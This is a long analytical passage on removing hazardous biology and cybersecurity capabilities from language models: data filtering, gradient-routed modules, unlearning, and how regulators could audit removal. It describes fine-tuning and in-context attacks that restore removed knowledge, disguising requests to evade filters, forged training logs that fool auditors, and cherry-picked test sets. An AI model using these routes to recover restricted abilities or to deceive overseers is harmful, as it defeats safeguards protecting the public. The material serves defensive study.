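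A regulator could avoid much of this expense by accepting filters on the current model and requiring data filtering for the next one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so the wait might be short. However, a new release does not necessarily involve new pretraining.

### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filters also make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Raising the threshold for flagging a document would keep more useful text in the training data, but also more dangerous text. The model then learns from whatever hazardous text the filter missed.

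Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), trains on the hazardous text but controls where the learning goes. In each layer of the model, the developer reserves a few weights for the subject to be removed. For biology, training follows these rules:

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
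| Labelled as something else | All except the biology weights | General weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

The first rule keeps biology out of the general weights. The second trains the general weights to work without the biology weights, so the developer can later set the biology weights to zero and still have a usable model.

Under the third rule, unlabelled biology text can change any weight, but it mostly changes the biology weights once labelled examples have made those weights good at biology. Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaked into the general weights of a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When 144 million fragments of Spanish went unlabelled, the general weights learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 fragments, or less than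 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The share was larger in smaller models, which suggests that leakage may shrink further as models grow, although 64 million weights is tiny by commercial standards.

A second experiment used English Wikipedia to train a model with 254 million weights. Biology made up 3.7% of the text, and the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labelling errors were realistic. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles. It also removed more than a stricter filter that took out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, and it kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. But it made training 5–6% less efficient on general knowledge.

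Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unrestricted model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million fragments of biology text, while SGTM and the strict filter each needed 92 million and the weaker filter needed 85 million. The original training set contained about 137 million such fragments, so an attacker had to supply about two-thirds of that amount after SGTM and a tenth after RMU. The fine-tuning seems to have retaught the SGTM model most of the subject.

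These scores measure how well a model predicts text, because models this small do too badly on WMDP for the results to be informative. Hazardous material would also be a much smaller share of a real training set than biology is of Wikipedia, which would leave fewer labelled examples for training the reserved weights.

### Sixteen configurations from one training run

SGTM produces two versions of a model, one with the subject and one without. Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a project by the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the model, alongside a large core. For an input h, the layer's output is

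output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where E₁ is the core, the other E terms are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Deleting a module has the same effect as leaving its m at 0.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module predict it together. The virology module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the core works with or without it.

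The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be turned on or off, giving 16 configurations. Filtering the training data would take 16 training runs to produce the same range.

Suppose a provider had built such a model and a regulator ordered it to remove the model's cybersecurity capabilities. The provider could immediately switch to any of the eight configurations, out of sixteen, that have the cybersecurity module off, without any further training. However, the order would have to match a module. Removing any of the four modules would not help with an order about chemical weapons, and if the order covered only exploit code, deleting the cybersecurity module would remove more than required.

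Roland and colleagues mainly tested the model with no module or one module on, but they also tested it with all four on. Virology performance stayed the same when the other modules were also on, even though the model had never trained with all of them active. This is encouraging for the untested combinations, but a provider would still need to test any combination it planned to sell.

### How GRAM compares with other methods

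Roland and colleagues score each model by its compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how well it predicts text on each subject at every stage of training. If a restricted model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training, its compute ratio for virology is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the restricted model matches the finished ordinary model.

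Even a model that was never trained on a subject can score well above zero on it, because predicting any text relies mostly on general knowledge of language. In a preliminary experiment with children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM with its deadlines module turned off scored 0.61. On topics the models were meant to keep, filtering averaged 0.96 and GRAM 0.95.

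The researchers compared GRAM with three main alternatives on the scientific and technical subjects. For the LoRA comparison, they trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that starts from a finished model and pushes its predictions on the forget set towards randomness. The table covers the five configurations with at most one subject switched on.

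| Method | Training computation for five configurations | What the provider has to run | Removal after a fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Five times an ordinary run | Five models | Mostly holds |
| LoRA adapters | About one run | One model with adapters | Mostly holds |
| GRAM | About one run | One model with modules | Mostly holds |
| MaxEnt | About one run | Five models | Mostly fails |

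GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. LoRA is probably the simpler choice for a provider that needs only one subject at a time, but its performance fell in every category when the researchers switched on all four adapters together, whereas GRAM's held up.

The attack in these tests was mild, using about half a million fragments per subject, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues call the attacker limited and expect more data to restore part of the ability, as it would with filtering. The result is enough to distinguish GRAM from MaxEnt, but it does not show that GRAM matches filtering against an attacker with plenty of data.

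GRAM's separation was also less strict than its name might suggest. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the idea as freezing the general weights while a module learns, but in the 800-million-weight experiment the general weights could learn from about half of the batches on restricted subjects. This setting improves performance when a module is on but somewhat weakens isolation when it is off. A regulator comparing two GRAM models would need to know each developer's setting.

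### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues next removed the labels from half of the training data, which is closer to what developers face with web text. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general data, so the shared weights were trained on about half of the restricted material. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module switched on.

The average compute ratio on subjects the models were supposed to lose was 0.85 for filtering, 0.85 for LoRA and 0.60 for GRAM. A filtered model that saw half the restricted text therefore reached the same level on these subjects, on average, as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. With GRAM, the modules probably absorbed much of the unlabelled material, as the reserved weights did in SGTM.

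This is GRAM's strongest advantage over filtering, because no developer can label trillions of fragments perfectly. But the researchers removed labels at random, while real classifiers make systematic mistakes. For example, a classifier trained on research papers might miss nearly every forum post about exploits. The cybersecurity module would then have few labelled forum posts to learn from, and might not absorb the unlabelled ones.

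### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The last GRAM experiment kept virology and removed the other three subjects, using models of seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM, LoRA and filtering gave similar results at every size. Larger models had lower compute ratios on the removed subjects, and fine-tuning restored less of their ability on those subjects.

Compute ratios compare each restricted model with an unrestricted model of the same size. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the subjects they were supposed to lose. A 5-billion-weight model with its cybersecurity module off could have a low ratio and still be better at cybersecurity than a much smaller model with nothing removed. A legal limit on what a model can do would therefore have to use a test of absolute performance.

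The evidence is weaker for the largest models, which the researchers trained only once each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM scored unexpectedly high on virology, which the researchers attribute to an interaction between model size and GRAM's settings.

GRAM is also not ready for use in a product. Roland and colleagues tested how well the models predict text but not whether they could carry out a task. They have not worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model into an assistant, and that training might weaken the separation between core and modules. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

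### Facts kept in a separate database

Limited memory language models take separation further by keeping facts outside the weights. During pretraining, the model learns to look facts up in a database, where each entry links a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Geri Halliwell, famous for, Spice Girls". To remove a fact, the provider deletes its entry. The model's designers found preliminary evidence that this works when they switched off the whole database and factual accuracy fell sharply. This test did not show whether any particular fact remained in the weights.

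Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested forgetting one fact at a time. They asked each question first with the database intact, then after deleting the fact's entry and every equivalent version of it, and finally with lookup also switched off. The audit covered 12,228 deletions across 13 databases and used six styles of question.

With lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 13 times. Very little of the deleted information seems to have remained in the weights, though the test used only plain questions. Raeesi and Roed did not fine-tune the model to bring facts back, so the figure is not directly comparable with results from the attacks on RMU or on filtered models.

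The model gave more deleted answers when it could still search the rest of the database.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, lookup on |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' own | About 46% | 0.7% |
| Basic facts only | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| With similar but wrong entries added | About 46% | 7.2% |
| With reworded entries leading to the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

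The last row shows that deleting an entry can fail to remove the intended knowledge. For example, someone might delete the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States but leave one that gives it as the seat of the US government. The 13.6% looks low partly because the model answered only a third of the questions correctly before the deletion. It kept about 41% of that accuracy.

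Raeesi and Roed conclude that how much the model forgets depends mainly on whoever manages the database. This would help a regulator, because an inspector can search a database for leftover entries but cannot search the model's weights in the same way. The design would suit an order to erase someone's phone number or medical history, but it would do little to limit a skill such as exploit writing. A provider would also have to build its model this way from the start.

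### Cybersecurity in Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

Anthropic has also tried to limit a commercial model's capabilities during training. Shortly before releasing Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it restricted its more capable Mythos model to selected partners because of concern about cyberattacks. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, quotes the company's explanation that it had tried during training to lower Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities more than the model's other abilities.

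Anthropic's statement describes an experiment but does not name a method or claim that it worked. The published comparisons do not show whether it did. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic ranks Opus 4.7 and its successor Opus 4.8 above Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity and far below Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 is therefore better at these tasks than Sonnet 5, even though Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's abilities and says only that it did not optimise Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity.

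Anthropic took a less active approach with Opus 5 by not training it specifically on cybersecurity tasks. It attributes any cybersecurity skill the model has to general improvement. Anthropic ran five cybersecurity tests, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's ability to attack simulated networks. Overall, Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and weaker than Mythos 5. It had improved at finding software flaws but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

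Apart from this gap, the two models are close in capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts Opus 5 ahead of all other models on some tests of coding and office work, but behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, cites Anthropic's index of general capability, which gives Opus 5 an estimated 162.1 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, 161. If leaving out the training had made a difference, one would expect a specific weakness at exploits like this.

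But one would also expect this from a smaller model. Mowshowitz suspects that size matters too, because a larger model gains more on long, complex tasks, such as chaining several exploits together, than on everyday ones. Opus 5 may also have lacked some of Mythos 5's training for reasons unrelated to safety.

The gap did not last, whatever its cause. Mythos 5.1, released at the start of September, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every one, according to Anthropic. It is unclear from the scores alone whether Anthropic added cybersecurity training or general progress was enough. Mowshowitz had predicted in July that keeping the model smaller and leaving out cybersecurity training would not work for long.

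### Telling a reduction from an ordinary difference

Published results do not show whether Anthropic's choices reduced the cybersecurity abilities of Opus 4.7 or Opus 5. The models differ in size, data and training, and any of these could account for a gap in one subject. To measure the effect of a single choice, a developer would have to train two models that were alike in every other respect and compare their scores:

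reduction = score without the intervention − score with it.

O'Brien and colleagues could make this comparison because they trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. GRAM makes it easier, since developers can test a single model with a module on and then off. A commercial developer that changes its training data usually has only the model it released, so it would have to estimate how a model trained without the change would have scored.

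It could make that estimate from pairs of smaller models, or from the usual relationship between general ability and cybersecurity scores across many models. Either method would be better than comparing the model with one stronger model, though both could miss an effect that appears only at full size. Even a proven reduction might not be enough for the exploit-code order. Opus 5 had no specific cybersecurity training and was still better at cybersecurity than the model it replaced.

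## What successful removal leaves possible, and what it costs

Suppose a provider retrained its model without any text about exploits, and no attack could recover the missing knowledge. Users could still put that knowledge in a prompt, and the model could infer some of it from ordinary programming knowledge, so the provider would still need filters. The model might also be less useful to people who defend software.

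### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Language models can use information in a prompt without any change to their weights, even for tasks that were not in their training data. Researchers call this in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that it undermines the use of unlearning to control dangerous content. Let x be a question about the removed subject and p a text that explains the subject. Their claim is that

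original(x) ≈ unlearned(p + x).

With the explanation in front of it, the unlearned model answers about as well as the original did without it.

They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can restore the concept by defining a tiger in one sentence. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but the model would then get zebras wrong.

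The argument holds even if the unlearning method works perfectly. The best result any method could achieve is a model trained without any data about tigers, and the same sentence has the same effect on that model. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that providers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. They concede that filters have limits, because the harm in a request often depends on its context. Even a refusal can help an attacker by confirming that a particular recipe is dangerous.

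Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on models they had trained without hazardous biology papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of such papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when given the abstract.

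This result confirms that data filtering does not stop a model from using a fact supplied in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because a person who could paste in the abstract could also have read the answer there. A harder test would supply material that the user could not interpret without the model's help.

### Unlearning that also blocks supplied knowledge

Some imperfect methods do better than perfect removal on this test. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous subjects, often stopped the model from answering even when the prompt included the abstract. They recommend combining circuit breaking with data filtering. However, no model they tested, including those with both defences, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

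Ordinary unlearning can have the same effect. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, made two models forget 5% of the TOFU questions about invented authors, then asked those questions again with the answer in the prompt. On Gemma-2B, all six unlearning methods reduced performance by 15.5% to 100%. In one example, the prompt explained how an author drew on his Kuwaiti childhood in his French writing. Five of the six unlearned models still failed to answer correctly, and the RMU model produced a string of repeated syllables. RMU also scrambles activations, so the supplied passage itself probably triggered the failure.

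Peng and colleagues treat this as a defect, because they have privacy and copyright in mind. Someone who has had their records erased from a model may still want to paste those records in and ask for help with them. The proposed repair adds a third term to the usual loss:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain + μ L_context.

L_context is low when the unlearned model, given a forget question and the relevant passage, responds as the original model would. The coefficient μ sets the term's weight. With this term, average scores on questions with the passage supplied rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recall without the passage changed by only two or three percentage points.

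A provider therefore has to decide, for each subject, whether the model should still be able to use documents supplied to it. After an erasure request, the model should probably still be able to read the person's own documents. Under an order about exploit code, the regulator would prefer that the model be unable to use a supplied exploit manual, so the repair would make compliance worse. Peng and colleagues tested only invented biographies, so their results do not show how the same methods would affect a model's use of a manual.

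### A chatbot, a search tool and an agent

How much the regulator gains from removal also depends on what the model is connected to. With a closed chatbot, the user has to find the missing material first, but the model may still be able to explain it. Bogen and colleagues describe someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but does not understand parts of it. The model can explain those parts, or supply one harmless-looking detail about a single reaction.

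Removal could also make the provider's input filter more effective. A short question to the original model might have looked innocent, but an attacker who has to paste in a hazardous document gives the filter something to recognise. The attacker can respond by disguising the material. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, but the user describes the object without naming it, and a model that still knows enough chemistry can work from the description.

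A model with web search can find the document on its own. O'Brien and colleagues expect such a model to add little in these cases, because the attacker could use the search engine directly. Their reasoning is plausible when the answer is a single fact on one page, but less convincing when it is spread over many specialist papers, since choosing and combining them takes expertise that the attacker may lack.

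For a hosted model, the provider can at least control what the search tool returns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in databases that the model can search only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory and an anonymous customer could then use the same weights, but only the laboratory would have access to those databases. With an open-weight model, anyone can connect their own search tool.

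An agent, a model that can take actions through software tools, can use trial and error as well as documents. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, which might supply details missing from both the weights and the prompt. This matters particularly for exploit writing, because an agent can test code within seconds, while an experiment in biology needs a laboratory.

For agents, the provider can restrict tool use as well as text. Siddiqui and colleagues describe information-flow control, in which each document carries a label such as "restricted" and the system determines which labels apply to an output. A fixed rule can then block any output based on restricted material from reaching a particular tool. This can give stronger guarantees than a classifier, but only if the labels are correct. Determining how much each document influenced an answer can also take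 more computation than producing the answer.

### Missing facts and missing skills

A single sentence in a document can supply a fact that a model lacks, but a missing skill may be harder to supply because it consists of many pieces of knowledge and practice in combining them. Shumailov and colleagues allow for this when they define in-context learning, noting that models cannot perform some tasks perfectly from a description alone. The test by O'Brien and colleagues does not show how much harder a skill is to supply than a fact, because its questions required only finding an answer in a passage.

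Capabilities are also harder to remove than knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes knowledge as typically localised, and capabilities as spread through the model because they emerge when many pieces of knowledge interact.

Exploit writing, for example, relies on ordinary programming skills. A coding assistant that keeps those skills may lack only a relatively small amount of knowledge about exploits, which a manual could supply. A model too weak to follow the manual would be safer but would also be a poor coding assistant.

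A model may also be able to reconstruct removed information from the knowledge it retains. Barez and colleagues warn that a model could reconstruct security exploits by combining basic programming concepts, and Bogen and colleagues make the same point about deriving toxic molecules from school chemistry. Siddiqui and colleagues think controls around the model are best suited to this problem. A filter can act on a harmful answer whether it came from training data, supplied text or the model's reasoning.

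### Mismatches between unlearning's aims and its methods

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Most would remain even if the methods worked perfectly. The examples in the middle column are theirs or follow closely from their discussion.

| Mismatch | Example | Under an order about exploit code |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing outputs does not remove data | A filter hides a record that still influences the weights | The code returns when someone switches the filter off |
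| Removing data does not prevent similar outputs | An image model trained without unlicensed Mickey Mouse pictures can still draw him | The model writes an exploit using general programming knowledge |
| A model is not the same as its outputs | A user's prompt supplies details from which the model infers someone's health | A user pastes in a report of a software flaw and the model builds on it |
| Outputs are not the same as their uses | A harmless detail completes a recipe that the user already has | A criminal uses code written for a security test |
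| Unlearning has unintended effects | Removing some facts changes answers about seemingly unrelated ones | The model gets worse at finding and fixing flaws |

The Mickey Mouse example comes from CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Some were personal photographs that happened to show the character, and the model learned enough from them to draw something recognisable. A stricter developer could remove those photographs, and then perhaps other cartoon mice, but each step would take away more lawful material.

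For this reason, Bogen and colleagues tell policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare generative models to personal computers, which nobody has managed to make useful for everything except fraud. They also doubt that unlearning will improve much soon.

One proposal is for judges and regulators to decide what counts as "reasonable best efforts" in each field. A regulator might expect a company to remove specified training data and suppress related outputs. If the company did so and the model still produced something similar, the regulator would consider whether the company had taken reasonable steps to fix the problem, and would not seek a massive fine.

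This standard is sensible for a model that occasionally produces a phone number that was supposed to have been removed. It is less suitable for dangerous abilities, because one failure could do serious harm that the company's diligence would not undo. It also gives companies little reason to go beyond common practice unless the regulator raises the standard as methods improve. But a rule that treated every recovered fact as a violation would punish careful and careless companies alike, because neither could meet it.

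### Virology and vaccines

Researchers call it entanglement when useful and harmful abilities depend on the same knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which vaccine developers need and which could also help someone make a pathogen. To update a vaccine, a developer wants to know which changes help a virus escape existing immunity. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want to know the same thing. Changing the model's weights can't separate these two uses, because they differ in what the person intends to do.

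Researchers' tests reflect this overlap. One WMDP question is which viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, work efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. A model that fails this question counts as safer on the test but is less useful to doctors developing gene therapies, who need to know the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues faced the same overlap when they checked whether data filtering harmed useful knowledge. They tested high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genomics, which shared too much with WMDP. This was a reasonable way to separate the measurements, but it means that their finding of no loss in unrelated abilities does not cover the field where a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss.

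Removing cybersecurity knowledge could also lead a coding assistant to write less secure programs for people who have no interest in attacking anyone. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones. The provider's filters also have to recognise exploit code to block it, so even after perfect removal from the main model, the provider would probably have to keep the knowledge elsewhere in its system.

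### Measured losses on harmless questions

General tests can miss the damage that unlearning does to neighbouring knowledge. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for "knowledge holes", sensible questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answers are not in the forget set. They examined RMU, a version of NPO and two methods based on gradient ascent, all of which had seemed to do little harm on standard tests.

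They searched in two ways. For "adjacent" knowledge, they had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forget set. If a forget text described mixing two chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For "latent" knowledge, they trained another model by trial and error to write valid questions on any subject, rewarding it most when the unlearned model replied with gibberish.

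Another language model then marked the answers from 1 to 10. Ko and colleagues report that answers to 75.2% of the adjacent questions and up to 98.7% of the latent ones got the lowest mark, which usually meant the answer was incomplete or unintelligible.

The 98.7% figure shows that the search found real and repeatable failures, but not how common they are. Ko and colleagues kept only the latent questions that had already received the highest reward, so nearly all of them were bound to fail again. The 75.2% figure is more informative, because the researchers wrote the adjacent questions without looking at how any unlearned model answered.

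Even so, the unlearning in these tests was fairly crude. For three of the four methods, the forget set was 50 harmful examples and the retain set was 817 questions from one benchmark. The researchers trained those models until a classifier found no harmful answers. A provider that used a broader retain set and stopped training sooner would probably do less damage.

The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues tried two methods: teaching the lost material back to the model, and adding it to the retain set and repeating the unlearning. Both methods traded off restoring good answers against keeping the harmful material out, and both opened new holes while closing old ones.

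*PreUnlearn* (2026) uses groups of related Wikipedia passages to study which forget sets are likely to cause damage, so that a developer can check a set before unlearning it. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looks for knowledge holes in models that read both images and text. After unlearning, these models can give a poor answer or refuse when shown a harmless picture with an ordinary question.

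Losses of this kind are harder for users to notice than requests blocked by a classifier. Users can often see that a filter has blocked their request, and can then appeal or go elsewhere. If an unlearned model gives them a fluent but wrong answer, they may not realise that anything is missing.

### Repeated orders and combined safeguards

A provider may also receive more than one order. Barez and colleagues note that each new round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded, so the losses accumulate. If each round removed 1% of the model's remaining performance on some task, 50 rounds would leave about 61% of it. Handling several requests together might reduce the damage, but people would wait longer for erasure.

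Barez and colleagues also warn that safety measures can interfere with one another. Unlearning may make a model less robust in other ways, and combining several techniques may lower performance more than expected. A model that has lost one route to a harmful substance might propose another that is harder to detect. The paper reviews open problems and does not measure these effects, so a regulator should treat them as possibilities to test. The paper is more optimistic about privacy, which it considers the most viable use of unlearning.

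### When added effort is worth the cost

In response to what they call the "futility of removal", Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making a capability harder to obtain is valuable in itself. An attacker with unlimited resources may still succeed, but most realistic attackers have limited time, money and expertise. Someone who has to find the right papers, understand them well enough to supply them to the model, and get them past a filter may give up or make a mistake.

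The argument is strongest when every attacker has to make the effort. With a hosted model, each person who wants to supply a hazardous document has to send it through the provider's filters, and monitoring may catch them. With an open-weight model, later attackers can reuse a restored copy or a set of documents published by someone else, with almost no effort. The protection lasts longer if the material is scarce or if using it still requires skill.

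Siddiqui and colleagues argue this point without measuring it, and a low WMDP score cannot measure it for them. Direct evidence would come from an experiment that gave people a safe stand-in for the harmful task. Researchers would assign participants at random to work with no model, with the original model or with the restricted one. All three groups would have internet access, and those with a model could paste in whatever they found. If N, O and R are the shares of each group that complete the task, the share of the original model's help that removal takes away is

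(O − R) / (O − N).

Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with no model, 40% with the original model and 25% with the restricted model. Removal has then taken away half of the help the original model gave. If 38% succeeded with the restricted model, removal would have taken away only about 7% of that help, even if the restricted model scored no better than chance on WMDP.

The researchers should also record how long participants take and include both beginners and trained specialists, because removal might stop a beginner but barely slow an expert. Repeating the comparison on a legitimate task, such as finding and repairing flaws, would show how much the restriction hinders defenders. These experiments should be easier in cybersecurity than in biology, because participants can attack a deliberately flawed program on an isolated computer without endangering anyone.

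## How a provider could prove that a capability is gone

A provider that has restricted its model still has to convince a regulator that the restriction works. It could certify that it ran a particular procedure, such as unlearning an agreed set of documents. It could certify that the model rarely produces prohibited outputs under stated tests. Or it could certify that nobody can recover the ability within a stated budget of data, computing power and attempts. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the others are false.

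| Claim | Evidence | Access the auditor needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure: the provider ran this method on this data | Code, datasets, training logs, saved copies of the weights | The provider's records, and ideally its machines during the procedure | The model still has the ability |
| Outputs: prohibited outputs are rare in these tests | Results on randomly drawn requests | The service as customers get it, through every app and account type | Someone finds a request that works |
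| Recovery: no attack within this budget restores the ability | Scores before and after attacks, next to those of a comparison model | The weights, or for a hosted model every route open to customers, including fine-tuning | A better or larger attack succeeds |

### Why a record of the procedure proves little

The procedure claim can be enough when the law regulates the provider's conduct, for example when an authority has ordered the provider to delete a dataset. As evidence about the model, the claim is only as reliable as the method used. Even if a developer had kept flawless records of applying RMU to Zephyr, fine-tuning on ten harmless texts would still have restored most of the hazardous knowledge.

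The records may also be false in a way that is hard to detect. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest provider could claim to have retrained its model without certain data while leaving it unchanged.

Each training step changes the model's weights by averaging the adjustments computed from a small batch of examples. Different batches can produce almost the same average, just as 3 and 5 have the same average as 2 and 6. If a batch contained a record that the provider has to delete, the provider can search its other data for a batch that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way, then enter that batch in the training log in place of the original.

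Suppose the log lists the weights wᵢ and the batch xᵢ at every step. A verifier can rerun each step and accept it if

d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where g is the training rule, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε here is a small tolerance. The verifier needs some tolerance because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. A log with well-chosen substitutes passes this check at every step, and the deleted record appears nowhere in it.

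The same weights can come from training with or without the record, so an auditor cannot tell from the weights whether the provider trained on it. An auditor cannot rely on a plausible training log either. Researchers designed such logs for disputes over who trained a model, where a thief has only the finished weights and would have to invent the whole training history. A provider has the genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that used the record.

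Thudi and colleagues assume that the provider kept every intermediate copy of the weights, that the genuine and forged logs start from the same weights and use the same settings, and that training averages over batches. They don't restrict the order of the data, so a rule that fixed the order before training would presumably make forgery harder. They forged logs for standard models and datasets but concentrated on models trained with labelled examples, so it is unclear how practical forgery would be for a language model with billions of weights.

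"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only claim of unlearning an auditor can check is that the provider used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. The paper suggests verifiable computation, a set of techniques for proving that a computer ran a given program. These techniques could make that claim trustworthy, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the algorithm worked. If an order concerned exploit code, for example, forging the log would leave the model just as good at writing exploits, so testing that ability would be a more direct check than inspecting the log.

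### When the order of training matters

An auditor could also try to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions based on this comparison are generally impossible to audit, because the retrained model is unknown. It proposes testing for statistical independence instead.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, find a further problem. They study "local" unlearning methods, which use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent and the basic form of NPO. Suppose two models learned the same two datasets in opposite orders, so that their weights differ by Δ₀. In linear regression, after t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference is

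Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forget set and the step size. Unlearning magnifies whatever part of the difference the forget set can affect. If that part grows by 1% per step, it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. Eventually the models' predictions are so far apart that at most one of them can be close to the retrained model's.

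The proof covers linear models that have more parameters than they need and are trained in two stages, and it holds only after enough unlearning steps. It also assumes that both models should match the same retrained model, although a model retrained in stages would itself depend on the order of the stages. Giving each model its own target would not solve the problem in the long run, because the unlearned models would keep moving apart while the distance between the targets stayed fixed.

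Providers usually stop unlearning after a few steps, before the model collapses, so the experiments are more relevant to them than the theorem. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets, placing the safety data first, second, third or last. They then made each model unlearn the safety data and measured how far the probability of refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you" fell. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, unlearning with NPO reduced the average log probability of these refusals by 2.2 when the safety data came first and by 0.7 when it came last. The effect on school mathematics scores also varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

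The result does not apply to methods, such as RMU and SISA, that use a retain set, change the original training to prepare for unlearning, or give certified guarantees based on stronger access. A model could also lose an ability without matching a retrained model in every other respect, so the result does not make removal impossible. But for the methods it covers, a provider cannot test unlearning on one model and assume the same outcome on another that learned the same data in a different order, so an auditor would need to know the training history.

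### What 300 clean tests show

To support a claim about outputs, an auditor can draw requests at random and count the prohibited answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model goes through 300 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure in those 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% would take almost 3,000 clean tests.

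A bound of 1% would still allow up to 10,000 prohibited answers if the service received a million similar requests. The calculation assumes that whoever marks the answers catches every failure. If the marker misses a fifth of the failures, 300 apparently clean tests give a bound of about 1.2%.

The tests also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests amount to 300 prompts but may provide little more information than the original 30. The auditor should draw the requests, and every run should count, so that the provider cannot choose which results to report. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set, so a provider that ran 20 such sets would have roughly a 63% chance of getting at least one set without a failure.

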